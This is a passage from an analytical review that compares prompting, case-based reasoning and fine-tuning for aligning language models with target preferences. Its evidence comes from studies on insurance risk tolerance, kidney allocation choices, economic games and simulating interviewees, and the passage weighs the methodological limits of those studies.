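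The case-based system did better for Brie. It too was nearly perfect for Alex, and its second-best score was for Chad, so by the same arithmetic its score for Brie can't have been much above 85%. Its overall accuracy equals GPT-4's, so it must have done worse on the extremes, mostly on Chad, to offset its gain on Brie. Mainali and colleagues fairly call the case-based system more stable across targets.

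They attribute the language models' weakness to the difficulty of putting moderation into words. A prompt for Chad can say that he accepts a high deductible for a low premium, and a prompt for Alex can say the reverse. A prompt for Brie has to draw on both descriptions, and a phrase like "balances cost against risk" doesn't specify how much weight to give each. The case-based system needs no description, and its user can set the target to 0.4 or 0.6 as easily as to 0 or 1.

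Kitware (2025) similarly says, in a poster on medical triage, that earlier language model methods "lacked fine-grained alignment". It proposes a scoring method like that of Adams and colleagues, which accepts any number as a target. If that works, the limitation comes from describing a target in a paragraph, not from language models in general. GPT-5.4's response to numerical cost ratios in emergency triage also suggests this. Mainali and colleagues did not try either approach on the insurance questions.

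The way Mainali and colleagues built the labels offers another explanation. The original dataset describes people by two attributes, risk tolerance and a preference for having many alternatives, each low or high. Mainali and colleagues placed the four combinations on a single scale:

| Combination | Value |
|---|---|
| Low, low | 0.01 |
| Low, high | 0.34 |
| High, low | 0.67 |
| High, high | 1.00 |

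They then trained a regression network, a small neural network that outputs a number, to assign a risk tolerance to every option of every question.

No one in the original data has a value of 0.5, so Brie's correct answers depend on how the network fills the gap. If the four options of a question had exactly the values in the table, the option at 0.34 would be correct for Brie because it is 0.16 from 0.5, and the option at 0.67 would be wrong because it is 0.17 away. A tiny change in the network's output would reverse that. A language model can't tell from the word "moderate" which of the two to pick, and a sensible human adviser would have the same trouble.

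The middle of the scale may not measure moderate risk tolerance. If the first word in each pair refers to risk tolerance, as the scale implies, then people at 0.01 and 0.34 are equally cautious and differ only in how many alternatives they like to have. The case-based system could learn such quirks from 5,000 questions that the same network had labelled, while the language models had only the ordinary meaning of the words.

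The voting rule may also have hurt the results for Brie, because subtracting votes can backfire when two targets share a correct answer. Suppose the most cautious plan is correct for both Alex and Brie. Under Brie's prompt, the model picks it three times and the next plan twice. The program then subtracts three votes for the cautious plan under Alex's prompt and two for the riskiest plan under Chad's. The cautious plan ends with 3 − 3 = 0 votes and the next plan with 2, so the program picks the next plan, although a simple majority would have correctly picked the cautious one. Brie is most at risk because she sits between the other two and can share answers with either. On other questions, the subtraction could have helped her by removing votes for the extreme plans. Mainali and colleagues did not run the models without the subtraction, so its net effect is unknown.

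### Five thousand labels against three descriptions

Although the two approaches tied, which one is more useful depends on the data a user has. The case-based system can't run without labelled decisions, whereas a language model given a short description was nearly perfect for the extreme targets. With thousands of labelled decisions in numerical form, case-based reasoning gives the same accuracy without calling a language model and handles intermediate targets better.

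That second conclusion depends on how familiar the new decisions are. The training and test questions were drawn at random from the same 20 types, so the library held about 250 examples of each type on average, many of them probably close to the test question. A new kind of insurance cost would be a harder test for the case-based system, and the language models might then outperform it.

The case-based system also received each scenario as structured numbers, while the language models received it as prose. Mainali and colleagues acknowledge that this makes a fair comparison difficult. Converting scenarios into numbers is easy for insurance plans, which already consist of numbers, but it would be much harder for the warehouse fire, where the facts that matter are who did what and why.

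Alex, Brie and Chad are also fictional, and the correct answers were generated by a network rather than taken from people's choices. The test covers one attribute, risk tolerance, so it does not measure how a system handles cases in which caution conflicts with another value. It was run only once, on a fixed set of questions. An accuracy of 89% here means that a system reproduced a constructed scale of risk tolerance. It does not establish that the system could predict what a cautious person would buy.

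The most useful missing comparison is with a language model that has access to the same 5,000 labelled questions. It could retrieve similar ones into its prompt, or researchers could fine-tune it on all of them. Mainali and colleagues ask whether training on moderate choices would improve the score for Brie. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) gives some reason to expect that it would. It compared prompts, examples in the prompt and further training as ways to change a model's willingness to take risks, and found that training was the most stable and effective.

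## Kidney allocation: fine-tuning on human choices against examples in the prompt

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) tried to predict real people's choices, whereas the correct answers came from a neural network in the insurance test and from the researchers who wrote the scenarios in the original triage test. Dickerson's team trained models on many people's pooled choices and, in a separate test, put one person's choices in the prompt as examples. Training raised accuracy by 13 to 21 points, while the examples made little difference on average.

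The choices come from an online survey that McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) ran for *Indecision Modeling*. Each participant saw 40 pairs of imaginary patients and decided which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney, knowing the other would probably die within a year. The patients differed in age (25 to 70), drinks per day before diagnosis (1 to 5) and number of dependent children (0 to 2). One group of 132 people had to pick a patient, while another 132 could also choose to flip a coin. The pairs were random, so people in the same group rarely judged the same pair.

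### Training on everyone's choices at once

Dickerson and colleagues used 30 choices from each person for training (3,960 in all) and the other 10 for testing (1,320 in all). Each training example contains the task, the two patients and the choice, but does not identify the person who made it. For each base model, they trained one LoRA adapter on the forced choices and another on the choices that allowed a coin flip, with one pass through the data.

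The table gives the percentage of test choices that each model predicted correctly.

| Model | Forced choice, before | Forced choice, after | Coin flip allowed, before | Coin flip allowed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.3 | 69.3 | 40.9 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9 | 73.6 | 45.9 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 58.0 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 65.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.1 | 72.1 | 41.4 | 56.4 |
| Small neural network | – | 76.6 | – | 66.6 |
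| Decision tree | – | 77.6 | – | 64.4 |

The standard error of each score is a little over 1 point, so chance can't explain gains of this size. The gains also aren't limited to one model family, although the 14-billion-parameter Qwen did better than the larger Gemma. After tuning, the models chose the lighter drinker more often, which brought them closer to people's choices.

The scores before training are a weak baseline, however, because the prompt asked the models to choose a patient without describing what the participants valued. Such a description would have been easy to write, since McElfresh and colleagues found that people generally favoured patients who were younger, drank less and had more dependents. Describing the target had helped a lot on the triage questions, so a sentence or two might have achieved part of the gain here without training, but Dickerson and colleagues did not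 test this.

### A decision tree does just as well

The last two rows of the table are for models trained only on the kidney choices. The decision tree gives an answer after at most four yes-or-no tests on a pair, such as whether patient A is over 50. The neural network has two layers of 32 and 16 units. It has about 800 parameters if its inputs are the six numbers that describe a pair, compared with 14 billion for Qwen.

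On forced choices, Qwen got about one more test decision right than the network and about 12 fewer than the tree. It also finished between them with the coin flip. These differences are too small to be meaningful. The other three language models did clearly worse than the tree in both versions, by 4 to 8 points.

So whatever Qwen had learned about medicine and ethics before fine-tuning gave it no measurable advantage. That makes sense, since six numbers describe each pair completely and 3,960 examples are plenty for learning how people weigh them. Case-based reasoning had likewise matched GPT-4 on the insurance questions. For cases like these, a hospital would have little reason to fine-tune a language model, because a decision tree is cheaper and its rules fit on a page.

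A language model might still be worth using if the cases were written in prose or included facts missing from the training data. A fine-tuned language model can process a sentence such as "she has waited nine years", which a decision tree trained on age, drinking and dependents cannot use. This experiment doesn't show whether the model would give that fact the same weight as people do.

### How well could any shared predictor do?

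The models may also have tied because none of them could have scored much higher. Each makes the same prediction for everyone who sees a given pair, even though people choose differently.

In a smaller study, McElfresh and colleagues showed every participant the same 15 pairs of patients. On the first pair, 38 people chose one patient and 22 chose the other. A program with no information about who is deciding does best by always predicting the more popular patient, which is right for 38 of the 60 people, or 63.3%. On the third pair the split was 57 to 3, so the limit is 95%. Across these two pairs, the program's accuracy can't exceed 79.2%, however much data it has.

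In general, if $p_c(x)$ is the share of people who choose option $c$ for pair $x$, and there are $n$ pairs, the highest possible accuracy is

$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{x} \max_c \, p_c(x)$$

Across all 15 pairs, 751 of the 900 forced choices went to the more popular patient, which gives a ceiling of 83.4%. A separate group could also choose to flip a coin on the same pairs, and did so about 30% of the time. With this third option, the ceiling falls to about 64%.

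The best scores in the main test, 77.6% for forced choices and 66.6% with the coin flip, are close to these limits. The comparison is rough, because the researchers selected the 15 pairs while the test pairs were random, and one of the scores is slightly above the limit from the smaller study. Nobody can calculate the limit for the random pairs directly without many people's answers to each one. But much of the remaining error, especially with the coin flip, probably comes from disagreement between people.

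(Researchers who study perception call this limit a noise ceiling. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) also calculates a stricter version, which leaves out each person's own answers when predicting that person.)

The language models may also lose accuracy because the paper's default setting samples each answer with some randomness. If the tuned models also ran this way, a model that had learned the 38-to-22 split perfectly would be right only 54% of the time on that pair. A model that had learned the splits for all 15 pairs would average about 74% on forced choices, 9 points below the ceiling. The network and the tree avoid this loss because they always give their most likely answer.

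Taking the majority answer from several samples would remove most of that loss, because a model trained on a population's choices should usually favor the popular answer. Dickerson and colleagues did not test this on the tuned models.

A predictor that knows who is deciding can exceed the shared ceiling, but its accuracy is still limited because people don't always answer the same question the same way. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people to judge pairs of kidney patients in three to five sessions and repeated six of the pairs throughout. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the pair involved harder trade-offs. For these six pairs, a model that always predicted each person's usual answer would therefore be right only 80% to 94% of the time.

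### Twenty past choices in the prompt

Examples of correct choices didn't help on Adams and colleagues' moral questions, where the targets were invented. Dickerson and colleagues' other test uses the choices of real individuals. The prompt tells the model that it represents a user's values and lists 20 pairs of patients with the user's decisions. The model then predicts that person's other 20 decisions. For comparison, the researchers fitted a separate tree and network for each person, using the same 20 examples. The table gives accuracy in per cent over each group's 2,640 decisions.

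| Model | Forced choice, no examples | Forced choice, 20 examples | Coin flip allowed, no examples | Coin flip allowed, 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56.3 | 57.5 | 45.9 | 48.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.2 | 64.1 | 51.6 | 54.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5 | 64.2 | 47.2 | 54.3 |
| GPT-4o | 60.5 | 57.2 | 47.5 | 44.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.5 | 51.0 | 40.6 | 42.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.2 | 58.0 | 44.5 | 47.2 |
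| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.9 | 54.4 | 48.2 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.9 | 61.0 | 46.6 | 47.4 |
| Decision tree per person | – | 76.6 | – | 71.1 |
| Neural network per person | – | 82.4 | – | 76.1 |

With forced choices, the examples raised the scores of four models and lowered those of the other four, for an average change of −0.2 points. With the coin flip, six models improved and the average gain was 1.3 points. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that examples in the prompt do not reliably recover an individual's moral preferences.

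The per-person network's results make this conclusion convincing for most of these models. Given the same 20 examples and test decisions as the language models, the network beat the best of them by 18 points on forced choices and 22 with the coin flip. The examples therefore contained enough information about each person to predict their choices better, but the language models failed to use it. One possible reason is that training adjusts the network's weights until it reproduces the 20 choices, whereas a prompted model has to infer from the prompt, with its weights fixed, how the person weighs a year of age against a daily drink.

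Gemini 2.5 Pro is an exception, gaining about 6 points on forced choices and 7 with the coin flip, too much to be chance with this many decisions. It reasons before it answers, which may help, but DeepSeek-R1 also does this and gained about 1 point. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025. Current models might learn more from the same prompt, so the average is a poor guide to how much examples can help now.

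The format may also have weakened the effect of the examples. By default, the study kept each model's earlier answers in the conversation. If it did so here, by the last question the prompt contained 20 of the person's decisions and 19 of the model's guesses, many of them wrong.

### Why this is not a direct contest

Qwen's 76.7% after fine-tuning is not directly comparable with the best prompted model's 64.2%, because the two methods had different information. The adapters were trained on 3,960 choices by everyone in the group, with nothing to identify whose choice they were predicting. The prompted models had only 20 choices, all from the person whose decisions they had to predict. A fine-tuned model could therefore do well by learning what most people prefer, while a prompted model had to infer one person's preferences.

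Gemma 3 27B is also the only base model that appears in both tests. Fine-tuning an adapter raised its accuracy on forced choices from 56.1% to 72.1%, while putting examples in the prompt lowered it from 53.5% to 51.0%. Fine-tuning clearly did better for this model, but it used 198 times as many labelled choices.

A small network trained on the pooled choices scored 76.6% on forced choices and 66.6% when people could flip a coin. Fitted to one person's 20 choices, it scored 82.4% and 76.1%. This suggests that knowing who was deciding helped the network more than thousands of extra examples from other people. The tree did no better on forced choices when fitted to one person, but it gained 7 points when people could flip a coin. The test decisions were not identical, since one test used the last 10 choices per person and the other used 20, but that is unlikely to explain gains of 6 to 10 points.

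Keswani and colleagues found the same pattern with a different model. They followed Dickerson and colleagues' procedure to fine-tune GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on half of all their participants' choices. GPT-2 made more errors than networks trained separately for each person, even for people whose answers were stable. But they trained the personal networks on 80% of each person's choices, so this comparison doesn't hold the training data equal either.

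To compare the two methods using the same labels and base model, researchers could train an adapter on one person's 20 choices and test it against the 20-example prompt (a later section covers adapters for individual people). Or they could put all 3,960 pooled choices in the prompt, which would take roughly a quarter of a million tokens, within the limit of the Gemini models in the test. Dickerson and colleagues tried neither. Their results show that fine-tuning works on pooled choices and that most of the prompted models learned little from one person's examples, but they don't show how much of the gap comes from the method rather than from the different labels and base models.

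### Coin flips in the wrong places

Forcing people to choose can hide their reluctance, so the option to flip a coin matters. On the tenth of the 15 fixed pairs, people who had to choose favoured one patient by 54 to 6. In another group that could flip a coin, 35 people did so, 22 chose the patient the first group favoured and 5 chose the other. A model trained only on forced choices would learn a strong preference for one patient, even though most people who could flip a coin did so.

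Before fine-tuning, none of the four base models chose to flip a coin, and larger prompted models seldom did. When Dickerson and colleagues replaced the coin flip with other ways to avoid choosing, such as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information", the models still nearly always picked a patient.

Fine-tuning made all four models flip coins, but often for the wrong pairs of patients. More than 60% of the models' flips were for pairs where the person had picked a patient, and the models missed more than 75% of the flips that people made. Dickerson and colleagues take this as a sign that the models can't learn the subtler parts of human preferences.

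But some of these errors are unavoidable for any predictor that has no information about who is deciding. Suppose a program were given the exact share of people who flipped on each of the 15 fixed pairs, and flipped at random at the same rate on each pair. About 65% of its flips would still be in cases where the person had picked a patient, and it would miss about 65% of people's flips. A program designed only for the highest accuracy would flip on just the tenth pair, where flipping was the most common answer, and would miss 87% of people's flips. The tuned models' errors are in a similar range, so they may reflect the lack of information about who is deciding as much as a failure to learn.

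People differ a great deal in whether and when they flip a coin. In the survey, 26 of the 132 people who could flip never did. McElfresh and colleagues fitted several possible explanations to the choices of the other 106. For 29 people, the best-fitting rule was to flip when the two patients seem about equally deserving. For 22, it was to flip when both seem highly deserving, and for 11, it was to flip when the patients seem very different, which is nearly the opposite of the first rule. A pooled model has to average over these habits. Twenty of one person's choices can reveal some of that person's habits, which probably explains why personal networks had their largest advantage when people could flip.

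A hospital might want a model to recognise hard cases and hand them back to a person. The tuned models' flips are of limited use for this because they indicate little about whether the particular person a model stands in for would have hesitated.

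## Economic games: training a preference into a model against asking for it

Fine-tuning for kidney allocation needed thousands of human choices, but training labels can also come from a formula. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) defined what a selfish player and a moral player each try to maximise. They calculated each player's best moves in hundreds of invented games and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the solutions. They also prompted GPT-4o to be selfish or moral. Fine-tuning worked better overall than prompting, but it taught the model some habits that neither formula supports.

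### Two preferences, one game

In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, one player chooses to cooperate or defect, and the other sees that choice before making their own. In one version, each player gets 65 points if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator gets 10.

A strategy $x$ states what a player would do when moving first, when answering cooperation and when answering defection. The player also has beliefs $\hat{y}$ about how other people play. The selfish player maximises its own expected points:

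$$U_{\text{selfish}}(x) = \sum_{\zeta} \eta(x, \hat{y}, \zeta)\, \pi(\zeta)$$

Here $\zeta$ is one possible course of the game, $\eta$ is its probability and $\pi$ is the number of points the player gets from it. The moral player gives equal weight to a second question, which is how many points it would get if the other player used the same strategy:

$$U_{\text{moral}}(x) = (1-\kappa) \sum_{\zeta} \eta(x, \hat{y}, \zeta)\, \pi(\zeta) + \kappa \sum_{\zeta} \eta(x, x, \zeta)\, \pi(\zeta), \qquad \kappa = 0.5$$

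This is a version of Kant's idea that one should act as one would want everyone to act. It is not altruism, because the formula does not include the other player's points.

Lu and colleagues fixed the beliefs at 33% cooperation from first movers, 28% in answer to cooperation and 11% in answer to defection. These were the average guesses of 112 people who had played the games in an earlier experiment. With these beliefs, a first mover expects 0.28 × 65 + 0.72 × 10 = 25.4 points from cooperating and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 25 = 32.2 from defecting. Each player is equally likely to move first or second, which gives these totals for three of the eight possible strategies:

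| Strategy | Expected points | Points if both play this way | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 39.3 | 25 | 32.2 |
| Cooperate when first, defect when second | 35.9 | 50 | 43.0 |
| Cooperate when first, copy the other player when second | 31.8 | 65 | 48.4 |

The selfish player always defects, and the moral player cooperates with anyone who cooperates. But the moral formula can produce odd choices. If mutual cooperation gives each player only 45, two players who exploit cooperators do better on average, with 50 (90 for one and 10 for the other), so the moral player should defect against someone who has just cooperated.

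Lu and colleagues wrote 400 training examples for each player, all of them prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs. Each example contains the game, a worked calculation and the best strategy. In 320 of them, that strategy differs from what other kinds of player, such as altruists, would choose.

### Asking for selfishness and training for it

The tests used six sets of payoffs for each of three games, with 50 runs per set. Two of the games were not in the training data. In the trust game, the first player can invest money, which grows, and the second player either returns a share or keeps everything. In the ultimatum game, the first player proposes an equal or unequal split of 100 points. If the second player refuses an unequal split, both get 10.

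The table shows the second player's decisions because a self-interested second player has one correct choice, whatever it believes about others. The figures are percentages of runs.

| Second player's decision | Self-interest prescribes | GPT-4o, untouched | GPT-4o, prompted to be selfish | GPT-4o, trained to be selfish | o3-mini, untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma: cooperates after cooperation | 0 | 98 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
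| Dilemma: cooperates after defection | 0 | 2 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Trust: returns a share | 0 | 95 | 97 | 55 | 0 |
| Ultimatum: accepts an unequal split | 100 | 92 | 95 | 56 | 100 |

Averaged over the four decisions, the untouched model follows self-interest 49% of the time, the prompted model 41% and the trained model 75%. (The untouched model's prompt already asks it to maximise its points, so this is not a baseline without a target.)

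The selfish prompt matched the formula only in the ultimatum game, where the untouched model already accepted most offers. In the dilemma, it made the model's response to defection much worse. With the payoffs in the example above, the prompted model cooperated after defection in 63% of runs, earning 10 points when it could have had 25, which is not the best choice under either formula. The model may have misread the options, since its responses to defection depended heavily on wording. With the instructions from the original human experiment, the untouched model cooperated after defection 95% of the time instead of 2%.

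Training corrected both decisions in the dilemma and about half of the trust decisions, but it made the model refuse low offers in the ultimatum game. The model accepted every offer of 35 or 40 points, 24% of 25-point offers and none of the 15-point offers, although refusing left it with only 10 points.

The trained model also cooperated when moving first and defected when moving second in all six versions of the dilemma, even though its own stated beliefs always made defection more profitable for the first mover. Lu and colleagues suggest that it cooperated when moving first because their selection of examples favoured games in which doing so was profitable. Since its answer was the same in every version, the model may have learned that answer instead of how to calculate the more profitable move.

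### The moral target is harder to test

In most of the dilemmas, GPT-4o's default choice already matches the moral formula, so a high score on them is weak evidence about either method. The useful dilemmas are those where the two differ. The last column shows a version without the "identity cues" that Lu and colleagues added in fine-tuning.

| Second player's decision | Moral formula prescribes | Untouched | Prompted to be moral | Trained to be moral | Trained, no identity cues |
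|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 65: cooperates after cooperation | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 45: cooperates after cooperation | 0 | 90 | 98 | 32 | 0 |
| Trust, returning pays 50 each: returns a share | 0 | 87 | 100 | 65 | 8 |
| Trust, returning pays 70 each: returns a share | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ultimatum: accepts an unequal split | 100 | 92 | 52 | 49 | 86 |

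The prompted model seems to have applied the everyday meaning of "moral". It cooperated almost always and refused unfair offers, although accepting them scores better under the formula because refusing only loses points. Training brought the model closer to the formula in cases where the formula differs from ordinary niceness, and it worked best without the identity cues.

That version is the study's strongest evidence that a formula can be trained into a model. Although it had never trained on a trust game, it distinguished games in which returning money raises the players' combined points from those in which it doesn't. Lu and colleagues describe the effect of identity cues as limited, but removing them also cut the selfish model's returns in the trust game from 55% to 9%.

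### Following a formula is different from playing like a person

People in the original experiment returned cooperation 31% of the time, returned money 33% of the time and accepted 91% of unequal splits. They also responded to incentives, cooperating as first movers 18% of the time when mutual cooperation paid 45 and up to 43% of the time when it paid 75.

None of the main GPT-4o versions plays the way people do. Across the seven kinds of decision in the three games, their average rates differ from people's by 38 to 50 percentage points. The reasoning model o3-mini is closer, at 29 points, although it follows self-interest almost perfectly and people don't. A model can therefore match a formula well and still be a poor stand-in for human players. Lu and colleagues were not trying to imitate people, so this is not a failure here.

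Getting models to imitate human play is also difficult. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reports that differences between human and model play persist across model generations and prompting strategies. In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024), a model fine-tuned on people's results from a simple money-request game reproduced only the patterns in those results.

### Did the trained preference carry over?

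Lu and colleagues also tested the models on self-driving cars, using questions from a 2016 survey. In the scenario, the model is riding in a car that must either kill its passengers or hit a group of pedestrians. In 200 runs with ten pedestrians, all three models (untouched, selfish and moral) always answered that the car should swerve and sacrifice its passenger, so this question showed no difference between them.

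In a second set of questions, each model rated how likely it was to buy a car that saves the most lives, on a scale from 0 to 100. The selfish model averaged 87.5 when its fellow passenger was a coworker and 20 when it was a family member. The corresponding scores were 67 and 66 for the moral model, and 71 and 66 for the untouched model.

Lu and colleagues interpret the selfish model's drop as self-interest. But the model's character would die in both cases, and the selfish formula gives no weight to relatives. A selfish buyer should want the car that protects its passengers, but this model rated that car 0 with family and about 1 with a coworker. The moral model's answers are consistent but close to the untouched model's. This test shows that training changed some answers, but it doesn't show that the intended preference carried over.

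In the pricing test, two copies of a model sell competing products for 300 rounds. If each firm maximises its own profit in a single round, both charge 1.47, while a monopolist would charge 1.93. One prompt warned against undermining profits and the other pointed out that lower prices sell more. These are the average prices over the last 20 rounds of three runs:

| Model | Prompt that protects profits | Prompt that encourages competition |
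|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Trained to be selfish | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Trained to be moral | 1.64 | 1.44 |

Under the formula for Kantian preferences, the moral model should charge more than the selfish one. If a firm's rival copies its price, the firm earns most at the monopoly price, and the formula leaves out customers' interests. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the single-round equilibrium price is about 1.71, well above the selfish price of 1.47. But the moral model charged less than the selfish one under both prompts, and Lu and colleagues regard its low prices as consistent with Kantian preferences. The model may instead have learned something closer to ordinary fairness, or three runs may be too few to tell.

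The trained preferences carried over partly to the trust game and poorly to the ultimatum game, and the moral preference did not carry over to pricing. Lu and colleagues did not test models prompted to be selfish or moral on the car or pricing tasks, so a sentence in the prompt might have changed the answers as much as training did.

### An unequal contest

The training examples contained the full calculation, including the beliefs to use, while the prompts described the preference in a few sentences, without a formula. The models also had to answer in at most 20 characters, too few to write out a calculation. Lu and colleagues argue that a more detailed prompt would only hard-code decision rules, but their training examples spell out the same rules 400 times.

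A fairer test would give the prompted model the formula and space to reason, or put several worked examples in its prompt. Lu and colleagues tried neither, did not test retrieval, and trained only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The result for o3-mini suggests that a reasoning model may need no training to act selfishly in these games. However, *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) found that the newer GPT-5.1 was more cooperative than the other models it tested in a game where players take turns to claim money or pass.

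### Risk preferences fill some of the gaps

*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* adds the missing test of examples in the prompt. It used choices between lotteries, such as one with a 60% chance of $500 and a 40% chance of $200 against a riskier one, and defined the correct answers using six formulas for risk preference. Putting up to 40 randomly chosen examples in the prompt did not improve accuracy. Fine-tuning six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the correct choices gave an average accuracy of 83%. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the correct option over the rejected one, gave 91%. Perfect knowledge of the formula would give 97%, because the labels include some randomness.

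Prompts had a large effect on a different test, a 13-question survey of financial risk tolerance. Asking Llama 3.1 8B to play a cautious investor lowered its score from 25.6 to 14.7, and asking it to play an aggressive one raised it to 42.2. Training the same model on risk-seeking lottery choices raised it only to 28.9. So a description in the prompt can change a model's general attitude a lot, while training is better at matching a precise formula on questions like those in the training data. The study did not test the investor descriptions on the lotteries, so it does not compare the two methods directly there.

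Training can be very precise within a narrow task. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce how strongly a given investor would prefer one portfolio to another, not just which one the investor would pick. Their target risk-aversion values were 0.0001 and 0.0045, and they measured 0.00009 and 0.0046 on new portfolios. They did not test whether prompting could reach the same targets.

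Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, because they used the same description as a prompt and for training. The description is of an agent with the utility function $u(x) = -e^{-0.01x}$, for whom an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth about $38. The agent therefore prefers a sure $40 to that bet, but still takes a 75% chance of $600 over a sure $5.

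The teacher was a copy of the model with the description in its prompt. A LoRA adapter learned to match the teacher's word probabilities without seeing the description. The training prompts were 960 open-ended situations, with no labelled choices and none of the numerical menus used in the test.

The prompt worked about equally well on all four models. Training nearly matched it on two Gemma 4 models but fell well short of it on two Qwen models. Dhoot and colleagues also trained models on labelled menu choices and then changed the format, for example by hiding the decision inside a longer task. In the new formats, the best description-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time, against 46% to 57% for the menu-trained versions. These description-trained versions also beat their prompted teachers, but they were the best of twelve, so their scores are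 somewhat inflated. On Gemma, the menu-trained models did as well as the description-trained ones or better.

Training on the description also made all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards, which the description did not specify.

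## Predicting particular people and groups: past answers in the prompt, retrieval or trained adapters

The kidney study did not compare an adapter trained on one person's answers with a prompt containing the same person's answers. *InterviewSim* (Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2026) comes close to making this comparison. It uses 23,536 public interviews with 1,000 well-known people, including musicians, athletes and scientists, split into about 671,000 questions and answers. The oldest 80% of each person's interviews supplied the examples and training data, and the newest 20% supplied the test questions.

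Li and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as the base model. One prompt contained only the person's name, and another added 100 of the person's earlier questions and answers. They also trained a separate LoRA adapter for each of 100 people, on about 1,375 answers per person, and a single adapter on all 1,000 people together.

They scored the results in four ways. For open-ended answers, another language model rated from 1 to 5 how closely each one matched what the person really said, and checked whether it contradicted known facts about the person. It also inferred five personality traits from the generated answers and compared them with those it inferred from the person's real answers. The fourth score came from multiple-choice questions, which offered a fact from an interview alongside wrong alternatives such as its opposite.

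| Qwen3-8B with | Similarity of content (1–5) | Contradictions | Personality similarity | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 2.67 | 14.7% | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| 100 past answers in the prompt | 2.73 | 13.8% | 74.8% | 75.4% |
| One adapter per person | 2.44 | 16.6% | 77.8% | 79.0% |
| One adapter for 1,000 people | 2.33 | 18.2% | 61.4% | 76.3% |

The per-person adapters did best on multiple choice and personality, but the content of their free answers was worse than that of answers generated with no personal data. The personality gain is small. Each trait is rated low, neutral or high, and one step on one trait is worth 10 points, so a gain of 3 points equals a one-step improvement on one trait for about 30 of the 100 people.

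The adapters also had nearly 14 times as much data as the prompt, which may explain some of their lead on multiple choice. Li and colleagues tested longer prompts only with GPT-4.1. Going from 100 past answers to 1,000, or roughly 100,000 words, raised its multiple-choice accuracy from 87.3% to 89.3% and cut contradictions from 16.2% to 12.4%, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Training, by contrast, improved accuracy but increased contradictions.

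This test is unusual because the people in it are famous. GPT-4.1 got 85.9% of the multiple-choice questions right when given only a person's name, presumably because its training data included text about these people. When Li and colleagues extended three of the GPT-4.1 prompts from the 100 people with the most interviews to all 1,000, contradictions rose by between 27% and 40%. They attribute this to thinner interview coverage. But contradictions also rose with the prompt that used no interviews, so the training data probably contained less about the added people, and it would contain nothing about a hospital doctor.

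### Why multiple choice and free answers can disagree

Li and colleagues conclude that training captures how a person communicates but not what the person knows. The multiple-choice result doesn't fit this well, because that test is about facts and the adapters gained most on it. Perhaps the adapters learned many facts just well enough to recognise them.

Suppose an interviewee grew up in Leeds. After training, the model gives London the highest probability as her home town and Leeds the second highest. It answers correctly when the options are Leeds, Bradford and Sheffield, but when it answers freely it writes London, which contradicts the record. The untrained model might have written that her childhood taught her a lot, which is too vague to contradict the record. Training on thousands of words of first-person anecdotes probably makes a model more likely to name towns, dates and colleagues,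 any of which can be wrong. If the prompt contains past answers that mention Leeds, the model can copy the name from them.

Vague answers do well on the contradiction score, since a model that never wrote anything definite would score 0%. But the adapters also did worse on similarity of content, where vague answers lose points, so their disadvantage is probably real.

Training on choices can also leave free answers unchanged. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, wrote dilemmas around opposed preferences, such as taking or avoiding risks and wanting rewards now or later. A description of the preference in the prompt served as the baseline. Their own method, paired fine-tuning, trains the model on both sides of a dilemma $x$ in the same step:

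$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_+\, \ell(x, p^+, y^+) + \lambda_-\, \ell(x, p^-, y^-)$$

Here $y^+$ is the choice that fits preference $p^+$, $y^-$ is the choice that fits the opposite preference $p^-$, and $\ell$ is small when the model gives the fitting choice a high probability. All the training data were multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o rated how well each free answer fitted the preference on a scale from 1 to 10. The table gives multiple-choice accuracy in per cent, then the free-answer rating, both averaged over the two sides.

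| Base model | Description in the prompt | Ordinary fine-tuning on both sides | Paired fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 55.9 / 7.47 | 79.6 / 7.43 | 85.1 / 8.05 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.0 / 7.34 | 59.8 / 7.37 | 75.0 / 7.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9 / 7.16 | 86.6 / 7.62 | 88.9 / 7.94 |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the smallest model's multiple-choice accuracy by 24 points but did not improve its free answers. Paired fine-tuning beat the prompt on both measures with all three models. When trained on only one side, the smallest model matched that side 85.3% of the time, but its accuracy on the opposite side fell from 63.5% to 35.3%.

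Wang and colleagues also aim to infer a user's preference from three past choices instead of from a description. They report a 44.76% improvement in this setting, but they also give the same number in their main results as the accuracy on another test, so it is unclear what the figure measures.

### Four retrieved items against an adapter for each user

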